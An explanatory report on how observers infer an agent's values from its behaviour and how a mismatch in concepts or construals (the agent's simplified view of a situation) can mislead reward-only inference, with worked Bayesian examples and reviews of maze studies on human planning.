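# Whether people allow for an agent's different concepts when they infer its values from its behaviour

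## How values are inferred from behaviour, and why the agent's view of the situation matters

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do this all the time, and computer scientists write programs that do it from recorded actions so that machines can learn what people want. In this report, the agent is the one who acts, and the observer is the one who watches and draws conclusions. The observer usually assumes that agents act sensibly, and infers that the agent probably has the wants that would make its action sensible. But an action that is sensible given how the agent sees the situation may suggest quite different wants to an observer who sees the situation differently.

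*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a woman called Alice who wants a cup of coffee. She can go to a family bakery, which has delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, or to a fast-food franchise, where she will queue and overpay for something decent. She strongly prefers the bakery, but it is in a courtyard that can only be reached through another building. Alice thinks that building is locked, although it is open, so she walks to the franchise. An observer who knows the building is open, and assumes that Alice knows too, will wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food. The same walk would have supported that conclusion if she had known she could get to the bakery.

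Rane and colleagues call a mismatch of this kind, between the concepts an agent acts on and those the observer assumes, concept misalignment.

### From actions back to values

When planning, an agent uses its goals and its view of the world to choose an action. In inverse planning, an observer starts from the agent's actions and asks which goals or beliefs would have made them sensible. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) credits Chris Baker and colleagues with proposing in 2009 that people understand one another this way. Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning counterpart, estimates a reward function from a record of actions. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers.

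Estimating an agent's rewards is more complicated than copying its actions, but rewards carry over to new situations. For example, a program that sees someone push spinach to the side of the plate at home, and infers that they dislike spinach, can guess what they will order in a restaurant it has never seen. A program that only copies actions can't do this because it has no example of the person ordering there.

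The inference itself is usually an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a candidate reward function R and an observed path,

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / P(path)

The left-hand side is the observer's belief in R after watching. P(R) is the observer's belief in R beforehand. P(path | R), the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with rewards R would take this path. P(path) is the average of that likelihood over all candidate reward functions, each weighted by its prior probability. Dividing by P(path) makes the final beliefs add up to one.

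Most of the difficulty is in computing the likelihood. The observer works out how an agent with rewards R ought to behave. This gives a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each place the agent might be. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took. Rane and colleagues, like most people in the field, use a nearly optimal policy, in which better actions are more probable but worse ones are still possible. A parameter, β, sets the amount of randomness.

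A policy can be optimal only for a particular version of the task. The standard choice is the true version, meaning the real street plan with every open door. This is reward-only inference, because the observer has only the rewards left to estimate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer starts with even odds on whether Alice prefers the bakery or the franchise, and assumes that an agent who can reach both will go to her favourite 95% of the time. Alice walks to the franchise. The likelihood of this is 0.95 if she prefers the franchise and 0.05 if she prefers the bakery, so the observer becomes 95% sure that she prefers the franchise. If she does the same on three mornings, and the observer treats each morning as independent evidence, the observer becomes more than 99.9% sure. But if the observer knows that she believes the courtyard is sealed, the two likelihoods are equal,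 because she would walk to the franchise whichever place she preferred. The odds then stay even after any number of mornings.

Allowing for randomness does not correct the first observer's mistake. Random errors vary in direction and average out over many observations. But if Alice believes a door is locked, she takes the same other route every time, which looks from the outside just like a stable preference.

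Banerjee and colleagues write that the assumption that people act optimally is false in fundamental ways. They say it survives because it underpins expected utility theory, which supports algorithms that scale to large problems and generalise to new ones. General theories of how people depart from optimality have become available only in recent years, and one of them deals directly with what an agent leaves out of its picture of a situation.

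### How people simplify a situation in order to plan

In classic theories of planning, a person has a complete representation of the problem, such as a chessboard with all its pieces, and saves effort by searching only some of the possible sequences of moves. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) proposed that people also simplify the representation. They call the simplified version a construal and their theory value-guided construal.

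In this theory, a task is a collection of small cause-and-effect relations. In a living room, for example, someone who walks to where the couch is will hit it, and pulling on the coffee table makes the table move. A construal is a subset of these relations. It simplifies the agent's model of what causes what, but leaves the rest of the task unchanged, including what the agent finds good or bad. Someone whose construal includes the coffee table but not the couch will plan to drag the table backwards across the room, and will fall over the couch.

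That example shows why Ho and colleagues separate the making of a plan from its use. The agent makes the plan inside the construal and then has to carry it out in the real room. The value of a construal c (they call it the value of representation, VOR) is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the best plan according to the construal, U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the actual task, and C(c) is the mental cost of the construal, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of relations in it.

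Banerjee and colleagues describe a driver on a motorway who wants to overtake a slow car. Another car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the roadside. To put numbers on the example, suppose that a plan made with only the slow car in mind is worth 4, because it risks a crash in the passing lane, and that a plan made with both moving cars in mind is worth 10. Considering the parked car as well doesn't change the plan, so its value stays at 10. If we subtract one point for each car the driver has to keep in mind, the three construals (the sets of cars kept in mind) are worth 3, 8 and 7. The driver therefore does best to think about the two moving cars and ignore the parked one.

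Ho and colleagues tested whether people do anything like this by having participants steer a blue dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Every maze had black walls in the shape of a cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. Participants could see the whole maze. For each maze, the researchers computed the value of every possible construal and gave each construal a probability that rose steeply with its value. They then added up the probabilities of the construals that contained a given obstacle to predict how likely people were to take that obstacle into account.

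In the first experiment, which had 161 participants after exclusions, each person solved twelve mazes and then answered a question about every obstacle: "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" The answers tracked the theory's predictions. Ho and colleagues sorted the 84 obstacles into those the theory predicted people would include and those it predicted they would leave out. This grouping matched the split between high and low average awareness well beyond chance (χ² = 23.03, effect size w = 0.52). Reported awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.133 higher for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability of inclusion.

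Later experiments addressed some obvious ways this result could mislead. People might remember obstacles only because they had steered past them. So in one experiment, with another 162 participants, the obstacles disappeared as soon as the participant took a first step, which forced people to plan beforehand. On a random half of the trials, the questions came after only two steps. The relation held, with a coefficient of 0.115. People might also be poor judges of their own past awareness, so in a further experiment with 156 participants, half were asked a question with a right answer: which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The four mazes in that experiment contained obstacles that lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. Ho's lecture slides, *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, compare these obstacles to a truck blocking a distant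 bridge, which the driver never goes near because the blockage makes another route better. The theory predicted both how accurately people recalled obstacles and how confident they were.

Two control groups did no planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as an earlier participant had studied them, while waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's exact route. The theory of value-guided construal still helped to explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues had allowed for what these two groups remembered. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover, and linger on, the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. Ho and colleagues also compared the theory with ten other predictors, including two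 search algorithms and various distances on the grid. On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or the second most.

This is good evidence that people plan with part of a problem, and that the part they choose is close to the useful one. It is weaker evidence about how they choose it. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and solving the maze for each takes far more work than solving it once with everything included. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation is a standard of comparison, not a description of a mental process. In slides, Ho suggests that a person could start from an empty construal and add elements step by step.

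These experiments are rather reassuring for an observer, however. If agents left out only details that make no difference to their plans, they would take the same paths as agents who saw everything, and reward-only inference would do no harm. The parked car, for example, does not change how anyone overtakes. Alice's case requires a construal that omits a detail that does affect the plan.

### Construals that people keep too long

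Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get stuck in this way. Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Most people miss this because they keep thinking of the box as a container, but they accept the answer as soon as they hear it. Psychologists call this error functional fixedness.

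Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, explain why people may keep a simple construal after it has stopped working. Holding a detailed construal takes effort, as in the earlier theory, and so does switching from one construal to another. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho compares the situation to coming upon a large building in a city. One can treat it as a solid obstacle and walk round it, or as rooms and corridors that might offer a way through. Treating it as solid is a gross simplification but nearly always the right one, since people do not usually cut through strangers' homes.

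The mazes in the 2023 study work on the same principle. Their blocks look solid but have notches that a player can pass through. A participant can think of the maze as blocks only, which is simpler, or as blocks with notches. Participants completed twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. For some, the notches were of no use in training, so it was reasonable to ignore them. In the test mazes the notches were shortcuts, but many of these participants still walked around the blocks.

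Ho, Cohen and Griffiths ran two preregistered online studies, with 377 and 294 adults. According to Ho's slides, the effect of training in the larger study was about eleven times its standard error. The slides also report a smaller effect of trial number, so people's behaviour kept changing over the trials. A computational model that penalised both complexity and switching accounted for people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times. The reaction times are useful evidence because a participant who merely disliked the notches, or had never understood the rules, would have no particular reason to be slower when the construal was more complex.

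Two people can face the same maze with the same goal and take different routes because of the mazes they solved earlier. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar case from driving. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may have learned to ignore it. If the Californian drives straight over a frozen patch, an observer who assumes that both drivers see the ice will conclude that she does not mind the risk.

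### What attention lets in

The location of things, as well as habit, can cause a construal to leave out something relevant. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data from the first two maze experiments and added a laboratory experiment with eye-tracking. The ten rival predictors that Ho and colleagues had tested included an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal and the walls, but not its distance from the other obstacles.

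In the data from the first experiment, people's awareness of an obstacle rose with their awareness of its two nearest neighbours (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with their awareness of the two obstacles furthest away (−0.13 for each). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for value-guided construal, held for obstacles that were useless for planning as well as for useful ones, and reappeared in the laboratory. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues liken attention to a spotlight that falls on a region and takes in everything there, whether or not it is relevant.

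People also formed construals closer to the ideal when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side of the display, left or right, where a single spotlight of attention could cover them. An agent may therefore miss a useful detail just because it is on the other side of the screen from everything else of interest. People differed a good deal in how strongly location affected them, and a few showed hardly any effect. Those most affected also had the sparsest construals, in which they were highly aware of some obstacles and had little awareness of the rest.

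One weakness of the evidence is that it consists of people's own reports. Someone who hurriedly gave neighbouring obstacles similar ratings would produce part of the same pattern without any spotlight of attention. Hurried rating is a less likely explanation for the finding about left and right, because that finding concerns how well the reports match an independent prediction. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, called its methods convincing but thought its treatment of attention could be refined.

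The participants in these experiments were all agents. They solved mazes and either reported what they had noticed or revealed it through their routes. Nobody watched them and guessed what they wanted. There is good evidence that people construe the same maze differently and sometimes leave out what matters, but these experiments do not test whether observers allow for this. Testing that requires an experiment with observers, such as the one in which Rane and colleagues showed 100 people a set of paths through blocks-and-notches mazes.

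## What concept misalignment is, and how it differs from ignorance, false belief and disagreement

In the experiment by Rane and colleagues, the observers had to say whether each person walking through a maze had realised that she could pass through the notches. A person might not realise this for several reasons. She might know about the notches but not be thinking of them, or nobody might have told her about them. She might wrongly believe that they are sealed. Or the idea of a way through a block might never have occurred to her.

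Rane and colleagues do not distinguish concept misalignment from ignorance. Their opening example is someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. They say the person may not understand the lane, may be unaware of it or may not know about it, and they treat these explanations as the same. They point out that an observer who ignored all three might think the person was trying to get hit by a bicycle.

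### Two senses of the term

In the narrow sense, concept misalignment occurs when the agent plans with a simplified model of how the situation works and the observer assumes the full one. This is the sense that the mathematics captures. Ho and colleagues treat each cause-and-effect relation in a task as a function φ. It assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a state (how things stand at one moment, such as which square the agent is on), an action and the state that follows. The agent's construal c contains some of these relations, and the agent expects that

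P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏ φ_i(s′ | s, a), multiplying over the relations φ_i in c

The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is proportional to the product of the numbers that the relations in the construal assign to that transition. Relations outside the construal are left out of the product, but the list of states is the same as in the real task. An agent in this model can therefore leave out a relation that holds, but she can't add one that doesn't or divide the street into different parts from the ones the observer sees.

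In the broad sense, two parties have misaligned concepts when they sort the world into different categories. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) addresses this broader problem. One of its examples is an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both use the word "motion". The Aristotelian is trying to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian the paths of projectiles, so neither can assess the other's claims by their own standards. Another is young children who think a tall, thin glass has more liquid than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour equal amounts into both. The children lack the concept of volume, so an adult and a child might struggle to agree on how to share juice fairly. The observer can also be the one who lacks the concept. The paper describes a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and attributes the death to the system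 having no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

Misalignment in the broad sense can leave an observer unable to represent what an agent values. Suppose a child picks a tall glass holding 150 millilitres of juice over a wide one holding 200. An observer who describes glasses only by volume will conclude that the child wants less juice. But the child is choosing by the height of the juice, which no reward function over volumes can represent, so watching more choices will not help until the observer describes the glasses differently. Misalignment in the narrow sense can't cause this problem, because the agent and the observer share a list of states and the right reward function is always among those the observer could consider.

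### Five people in a bike lane

Suppose an observer sees a woman standing in a bike lane, waiting to cross, and wants to know how much she minds the risk of a bicycle hitting her.

She may know about the lane and not be thinking about it, which is the clearest case of concept misalignment in the narrow sense. She would then probably stand there whether or not she minded the risk, so the observer learns little about her values. The observer may still learn something if people choose their construals as Ho and colleagues propose. Suppose keeping the lane in mind takes one point of effort. That is worth doing if standing in the lane would leave her five points worse off on average, but not if it would leave her only half a point worse off. Her inattention is then evidence that a collision wouldn't trouble her much, but the evidence is weak because people also overlook things out of habit or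 because they are attending to another part of the scene.

She may never have learned that there was a lane here, perhaps because the paint has worn away. Again, the observer can't conclude that she accepts the risk. Most people would call this ignorance, because she has the same concept of a bike lane as the observer and is missing a fact about this street. The formal model still treats her the same way as the woman who is not paying attention, because her picture of the street leaves out the same relation.

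She may believe that the lane is closed to bicycles because she misread a sign about roadworks. The observer should not conclude that she accepts the risk. She may well care about the risk if she took the trouble to read the sign. She has a false belief, but she and the observer agree on what a bike lane is, so their concepts are aligned in the ordinary meaning of the words.

She may have no concept of a bike lane. To her, the street is a pavement and a road, and the painted strip is the edge of one or the other. The observer can't infer that she accepts the risk, or that she has any attitude towards bike lanes, such as contempt for cyclists' right of way. This is concept misalignment in both senses, because she leaves out the relation between the strip and the bicycles, and she divides the street into two parts where the observer sees three.

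Finally, she may fully understand the lane and not mind the risk. In that case there is no concept misalignment, and reward-only inference is right about her. The observer should still conclude only that she tolerates a risk of being hit, not that she wants to be hit.

In most of the real-life cases that Rane and colleagues list in their 2023 paper, someone is missing a fact. For example, people do not apply for financial support because they do not know about it, a driver does not see a car in the blind spot, and a surgeon does not realise that an instrument is still inside the patient. The driver knows what a car is, and the surgeon knows what an instrument is. If "concept misalignment" covers these cases, it means little more than having incomplete information about the situation.

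### Divergence and misalignment

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways people can disagree. They can evaluate the same thing differently, which is called divergence, or represent it differently, which is called misalignment. Divergence is the distance between two judgments. If Galileo had given a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the Sun is the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII had given it 0.1, their divergence would have been 0.8. Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking each person how similar various pairs of things are and checking how well the two sets of answers correlate.

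People's concepts can be misaligned even when their predictions or behaviour match. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so Galileo and the Pope could have agreed about the date of the next eclipse. Similarly, a visitor with no concept of a bike lane may stay out of it because her parents taught her never to step off the kerb. An observer who thinks she is respecting the lane will predict her behaviour correctly until she reaches a street where the lane runs along the pavement.

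People who seem aligned can also disagree. Two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research but disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory, because only one of them trusts scientists. Oktar and colleagues note that trust is itself part of how a person represents the issue, and that a study that asked only where vaccines come from would miss it, so the amount of misalignment researchers find depends on how much of each person's representation they measure.

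Misalignment in this sense is broader than concept misalignment. It includes differences in causal beliefs, so the woman who thinks the lane is closed is misaligned with an observer who knows it is open. In the vaccine example, Oktar and colleagues also count moral commitments, such as the importance of autonomy, among what a representation could include. If so, the woman who does not mind the risk is misaligned with a cautious observer too, and the term covers differences in what people want as well as in how they see a situation. That may be acceptable in a theory of disagreement, but someone inferring values from behaviour has to distinguish the two.

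The distinction explains why more evidence may not settle a disagreement. Suppose two people are undecided about whether humans are warming the climate, and both hear a source say that humans are. One thinks the source is right 80% of the time, and the other thinks it is right 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first becomes 80% confident that humans are warming the climate, and the second 20%. After a second independent statement, they are at 94% and 6%, though both have reasoned correctly from the same data. Similarly, more evidence may not correct an observer who misjudges how Alice sees the courtyard, even if the observer reasons correctly.

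### Whether a construal is only a false belief

One objection to the formal model is that it treats concept misalignment as just false belief. Rane and colleagues represent a construal by changing the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. The true function is T, but the agent plans with a different one, T̃. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) represents mistaken beliefs in the same way. Its agents act almost optimally according to an internal transition function that may differ from the real one, as when someone skids on an icy road because the car does not respond as expected. The algebra alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent has overlooked something or is wrong about it.

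Suppose a bicycle hits a person waiting in the lane 2% of the time. One woman is not thinking about the lane, and another believes it is closed. Both plan as if the figure were zero. If they are otherwise alike, they have the same T̃ and therefore the same policy, so each path is as probable for one as for the other. An observer who starts with even odds between the two explanations will still have them after watching all day.

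Aristotelian physics makes it hard to draw a sharp line between false belief and concept misalignment. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people's judgments about projectiles were closer to an Aristotelian theory of impetus than to Newton's laws, and they treat this as a false belief about how objects move. *Concept Alignment* uses Aristotelian physics as its leading example of a different conceptual framework.

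Lacking a distinction differs from being wrong about a fact, a difference economists have studied under the name of unawareness. According to *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), someone who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but doesn't know whether it is the case, while for someone who is unaware of it, the event is not "present to mind". *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes a model by the economist Jing Li that starts from a list of yes-or-no questions about the world. In those terms, the woman who misread the sign gives the wrong answer to the question "Is this bike lane open?", while the woman with no concept of a bike lane can't ask it.

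There is also a proof that unawareness does not fit into the standard model of knowledge, in which a person has a single list of possible states and knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Schipper's version makes three assumptions about a person who is unaware of an event E:

- She doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of E.
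- She is unaware of being unaware of E.

The standard model adds that everyone knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose that someone is unaware of E. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of her own unawareness. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know about her unawareness. But by the second, there is no state in which she knows about her unawareness, so she must know that she doesn't know about it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in the standard model can be unaware of anything. Economists avoid this contradiction by using several lists of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others.

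The theorem is about knowledge, but the models of construal, which are about planning, have a similar gap. Ho and colleagues give the simplified task and the real one the same list of states, as do Rane and colleagues. Their models can represent a woman who overlooks the lane, but not one who has no way of describing it. Banerjee and colleagues go a little further. Their construals remove whole objects from the agent's description of the state, though the objects still come from the modeller's list.

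A missing concept and a false belief also lead to different responses when somebody speaks to the woman in the lane. All the predictions below, except those in the last row, assume that she would mind the risk if she knew about it.

| Her view of the lane | Response to "You're in the bike lane" | Response to "Bicycles are using this lane" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of it but isn't thinking about it | Moves | Moves |
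| Never learned it was there | Moves | Moves |
| Believes it is closed to bicycles | Stays | Moves |
| Has no concept of a bike lane | Needs an explanation first | Grasps that bicycles are coming, but not where the lane is |
| Understands it and doesn't mind | Stays | Stays |

An observer may be able to tell some of these cases apart by following her around the city, without speaking to her. If she has a false belief about one lane, she will still be careful in the others, but a missing concept will affect how she behaves on every street.

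This reply shows that a missing concept is not the same as a false belief about a particular street. It works less well for the narrow sense, because the inattentive woman and the ignorant one both move at the first remark, and only what they say ("Oh yes" or "I didn't know") would distinguish them. A determined objector can also say that the woman with no concept of a bike lane falsely believes that no painted strip ever has bicycles on it, which would explain her behaviour in every street.

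Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* gives a way to tell whether someone is unaware of a possibility or certain that it won't happen. Someone is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit, and contract 2 makes the seller responsible. Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 and prefers both to contract 3, because she expects to pay the extra. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 and prefers both to 1. Nobody can be certain of both, so a buyer who is indifferent between all three is unaware of the possibility of a lawsuit.

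The test works only if she misses the clause in a long contract. Schipper accepts that if reading an offer makes people aware of what it covers, their choices reveal very little about what they were unaware of before. Telling the woman about the bike lane has the same drawback, because it changes the state of mind the observer wanted to learn about. Schipper also proves that a modeller can reproduce all an unaware person's choices by giving certain sets of states a probability of zero. He argues that these probabilities are the modeller's construction and not the person's beliefs. That seems right, but it is a point about interpretation, and the objector can accept it and still say that choices alone don't show whether a person is unaware of something or gives it zero probability.

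The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Donald Davidson's argument that no one could ever be in a position to judge that other people had radically different concepts or beliefs. To find out what people think, we have to translate what they say, and we can do that only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. This is a problem for the claim that some physicists cannot understand each other at all, but much less of a problem for the bike lane example. There, the woman and the observer share the concepts of a street, a bicycle and a collision, and the observer can use these to work out which concept she lacks.

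In the first four cases, the woman's standing there is poor evidence that she accepts the risk, so an observer who wants to know only whether she accepts it has little need to tell the cases apart. The differences matter more to someone who wants to predict what she will do next or to help her. There is also some evidence that people find some of these cases harder to recognise than others. Oktar and colleagues cite research on teachers, who are fairly accurate about which facts their students know but worse at recognising a flawed model, such as one of blood circulation that leaves out the lungs. People who allow for a missing fact may therefore fail to allow for a missing concept.

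### Wanting something under a description

A missing concept also affects what an observer can say a person wants. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's argument that we can make sense of someone's wanting a thing only if we know in what respect the person sees it as desirable. The thing need not be good in that respect, as long as the person thinks it is.

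The woman wants to stand in a certain spot because it is close to the crossing. The spot is also in the bike lane, but it does not follow that she wants to stand in the bike lane. She may not know that the spot is in the bike lane, or she may have no concept of a bike lane. A reward function can hide this, because a reward attached to the spot is the same however anyone describes the spot, and an observer can easily misread it as a liking for bike lanes. It is better for the observer to attach rewards to the things she has in mind, such as a short wait or an uninjured leg.

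This makes precise Rane and colleagues' remark that a person's concepts affect what the person is "even capable of valuing". The woman with no concept of a bike lane can't value keeping bike lanes clear. But she can value courtesy, and if someone explains the lane to her, she may well step out of it for the cyclists' sake. So some of what looks like a new value will be an old one applied to a distinction she has just learned.

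Schipper's model of choice includes the same idea. It gives a person a separate ranking of the options for each level of awareness, because an option can mean different things to her at different levels. Someone who likes onions better than any other food might rank them below another vegetable after hearing that a doctor suspects onions of causing a fatal disease. An observer who had watched her buy onions every week would have correctly inferred her preference as she then understood onions, but would have mispredicted her choice after she heard about the doctor's suspicion.

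## How concepts and values can be inferred together, and when behaviour cannot separate them

An observer who is unsure how an agent sees a situation can use joint inference, which estimates both the agent's construal of the situation and its rewards from its behaviour. Rane and colleagues tried this on a small set of mazes, and it got the right answer in a case where inferring rewards alone got the wrong one. But joint inference relies on assumptions about how people plan, and not all of them can be learned from behaviour, however much the observer sees.

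### The mazes and the four simulated agents

The mazes show Alice's walk on a grid. She starts at a blue circle. A pink square stands for the bakery and a yellow square for the franchise. Three-by-three blocks of blue squares stand for buildings. The dark blue squares in these blocks are impassable, like locked buildings, but she can walk through the light blue squares, which are notches. The two shades are easy to confuse.

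Rane and colleagues simulated four agents, each going through three mazes, for twelve paths in all. Two of the agents notice the notches in the blocks. The other two could also walk through the notches but never try, because they treat every block as solid. In each pair, one agent prefers pink and the other prefers yellow.

In one of the three mazes, an agent can reach the pink goal without using a notch, but in the other two, blocks surround that goal. Of two agents that miss the notches, the one that prefers pink therefore goes to pink once and to yellow twice, while the one that prefers yellow goes to yellow every time. Their paths look alike in the two mazes where blocks surround pink.

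To match all three mazes, Alice's story also needs the bakery to run a street stall on Saturdays. She buys her coffee at the stall on Saturdays and at the franchise on weekdays.

### Adding the construal to Bayes' rule

Reward-only inference estimates P(R | path), and computes the likelihood of the path from the true transition function T. Joint inference estimates

P(R, T̃ | path) = P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(path)

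where T̃ is the transition function the agent plans with. The observer computes the likelihood as in reward-only inference, except that the nearly optimal policy is now the one for an agent that expects the world to follow T̃. To find out only what the agent wants, the observer adds up the results for all the construals:

P(R | path) = Σ P(R, T̃ | path), summing over T̃

Reward-only inference is the special case in which the observer gives the true transition function a prior probability of one. Such an observer can never discover that the agent overlooked something, because Bayes' rule does not raise a probability from zero.

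### A worked example

This example follows the pattern of the mazes, but its numbers are invented, not taken from Rane and colleagues. An agent that thinks it can reach both goals goes to its favourite 90% of the time. An agent that thinks pink is unreachable always goes to yellow. The observer sees only which goal the agent ends up at. The agent goes to pink in maze 1, where no notch is needed, and to yellow in mazes 2 and 3.

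| Agent | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in maze 2 | Yellow in maze 3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Misses notches, prefers pink | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Misses notches, prefers yellow | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An observer who uses reward-only inference compares just the first two rows. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent prefers pink is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081), or 10%. This observer has to explain the visit to pink as a random slip.

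An observer who uses joint inference, and who starts by thinking all four agents equally likely, compares all four rows. The probability that the agent prefers pink is now (0.009 + 0.9) / (0.009 + 0.081 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 83%, and the probability that it missed the notches is about 92%. The choices are evidence that it missed the notches because an agent that prefers pink and misses the notches would probably make all three choices, whereas an agent that notices the notches must have slipped at least once.

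The conclusion survives a good deal of initial doubt about whether the agent missed anything. If q is the prior probability that it misses the notches, pink comes out ahead when

0.9q + 0.009(1 − q) > 0.1q + 0.081(1 − q)

This holds for any q above about 8%, so an observer can start out 90% sure that the agent noticed the notches and still conclude that it probably prefers pink.

Real paths contain more information than this, because notches are also shortcuts. For example, an observer might think there is only a 5% chance that the agent misses the notches, and therefore a 40% chance that it prefers pink. The observer then sees the agent walk all the way round a block that has a convenient notch. If an agent that had noticed the notch would do this one time in ten, and an agent that had missed it would always do it, the probability that the agent prefers pink rises to 78%. The detour affects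 this probability only indirectly, by changing how the observer should interpret the agent's other choices.

The example also assumes that what an agent notices does not depend on what it wants. On Ho and colleagues' theory of value-guided construal, an agent that wants pink has more to gain by noticing the notches. If the prior probability of missing them is 30% for an agent that prefers pink and 70% for one that prefers yellow, the probability that the agent prefers pink falls from 83% to 75%. The observer still favours pink, but less strongly, because that explanation requires the agent to have missed notches it had good reason to notice.

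### Discounting and correcting

An observer who takes an agent's construal into account may change their conclusion in two ways. They may discount a choice, treating it as weaker evidence of the agent's values because the agent may not have seen its options. Or they may correct the conclusion, deciding that the agent prefers something other than what its choices suggest at face value.

In the example, only maze 1 makes correction possible. Without it, an observer who assumes that the agent misses the notches stays at 50% for pink, just as an observer who knows that Alice thinks the courtyard is sealed learns nothing from her walks to the franchise. An observer who is unsure whether the agent misses the notches, and starts from even odds, gets 36%. Reward-only inference gives 1%. As the observer becomes surer that the agent misses the notches, the figure rises towards 50% but never passes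 it, because discounting can only return observers to what they thought before they saw the choices.

If we include maze 1 again, an observer who is certain that the agent misses the notches assigns 90% to pink. That figure comes entirely from maze 1, where the agent could see both goals and chose pink.

Alice's weekday walks alone therefore don't show that she prefers the bakery, although she does. An observer who has also seen her at the Saturday stall can conclude that she prefers the bakery, even though she goes to the franchise five times as often.

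### What the simulations found

Rane and colleagues ran joint inference and reward-only inference on the twelve paths. The two did equally well when the agent noticed the notches. They differed when the agent preferred pink and missed the notches. Joint inference gave pink the higher reward, although the agent had gone there in only one maze out of three, while reward-only inference gave yellow the higher reward with confidence. The remaining agent, which missed the notches and preferred yellow, is an easy case because it goes to yellow every time.

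This shows that joint inference can work, but the test was easy because the simulated agents used one of two construals and the program considered the same two. Rane and colleagues accept that such a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient in real settings, where there are countless more features a person might or might not have in mind.

The list of rewards was also short, which hides a difficulty. Alice may know that the building is open but dislike cutting through other people's buildings. She would then buy her coffee at the stall on Saturdays and at the franchise on weekdays, just as she would if she thought the building was locked. In the mazes, a large enough penalty for stepping on a notch makes an agent that knows about the notches behave exactly like one that doesn't, so observing them in more mazes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

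Both explanations imply that Alice prefers the bakery, so the conclusion about her favourite coffee holds either way. But how to help her depends on which explanation is right. If she thinks the building is locked, she would like to hear that it is open. If she knows it is open but dislikes cutting through it, a navigation app that kept sending her that way would annoy her.

### How costly it can be to ignore construals

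Rane and colleagues also offer a mathematical result about the cost of reward-only inference. Imagine two learners that watch an agent, infer its rewards and then act on them in the real environment. One uses joint inference and the other uses reward-only inference. According to the paper, the difference between how well they do, judged by the agent's true rewards, is at most

γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

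The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step from now relative to a reward now. |R|max is the size of the largest reward. The last factor measures how far the agent's beliefs about the environment are from the truth. For each state and action, we add up the absolute differences between the true probabilities of the next states and the probabilities the agent expects. This total is the L1 distance, and we take the largest one. It is 0 if all the agent's probabilities are right, and 2 if, for some state and action, the agent expects only next states that cannot happen.

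The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Its theorem limits how much a learner's performance, under a single method of learning, can change if it watches one expert instead of another. The first expert acts in the same environment as the learner, and the second acts in one that works differently, as when a self-driving car learns from someone driving another model of car. Both experts have the same rewards and behave optimally in their own environments. Rane and colleagues need a different comparison, between two ways of interpreting one agent.

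Another difference is that the second expert really is in a different environment, while Alice only thinks she is. This doesn't matter for a door she never tries, because she would take the same walk if the building really were locked. It does matter for someone who leaves the couch out of her construal and then falls over it.

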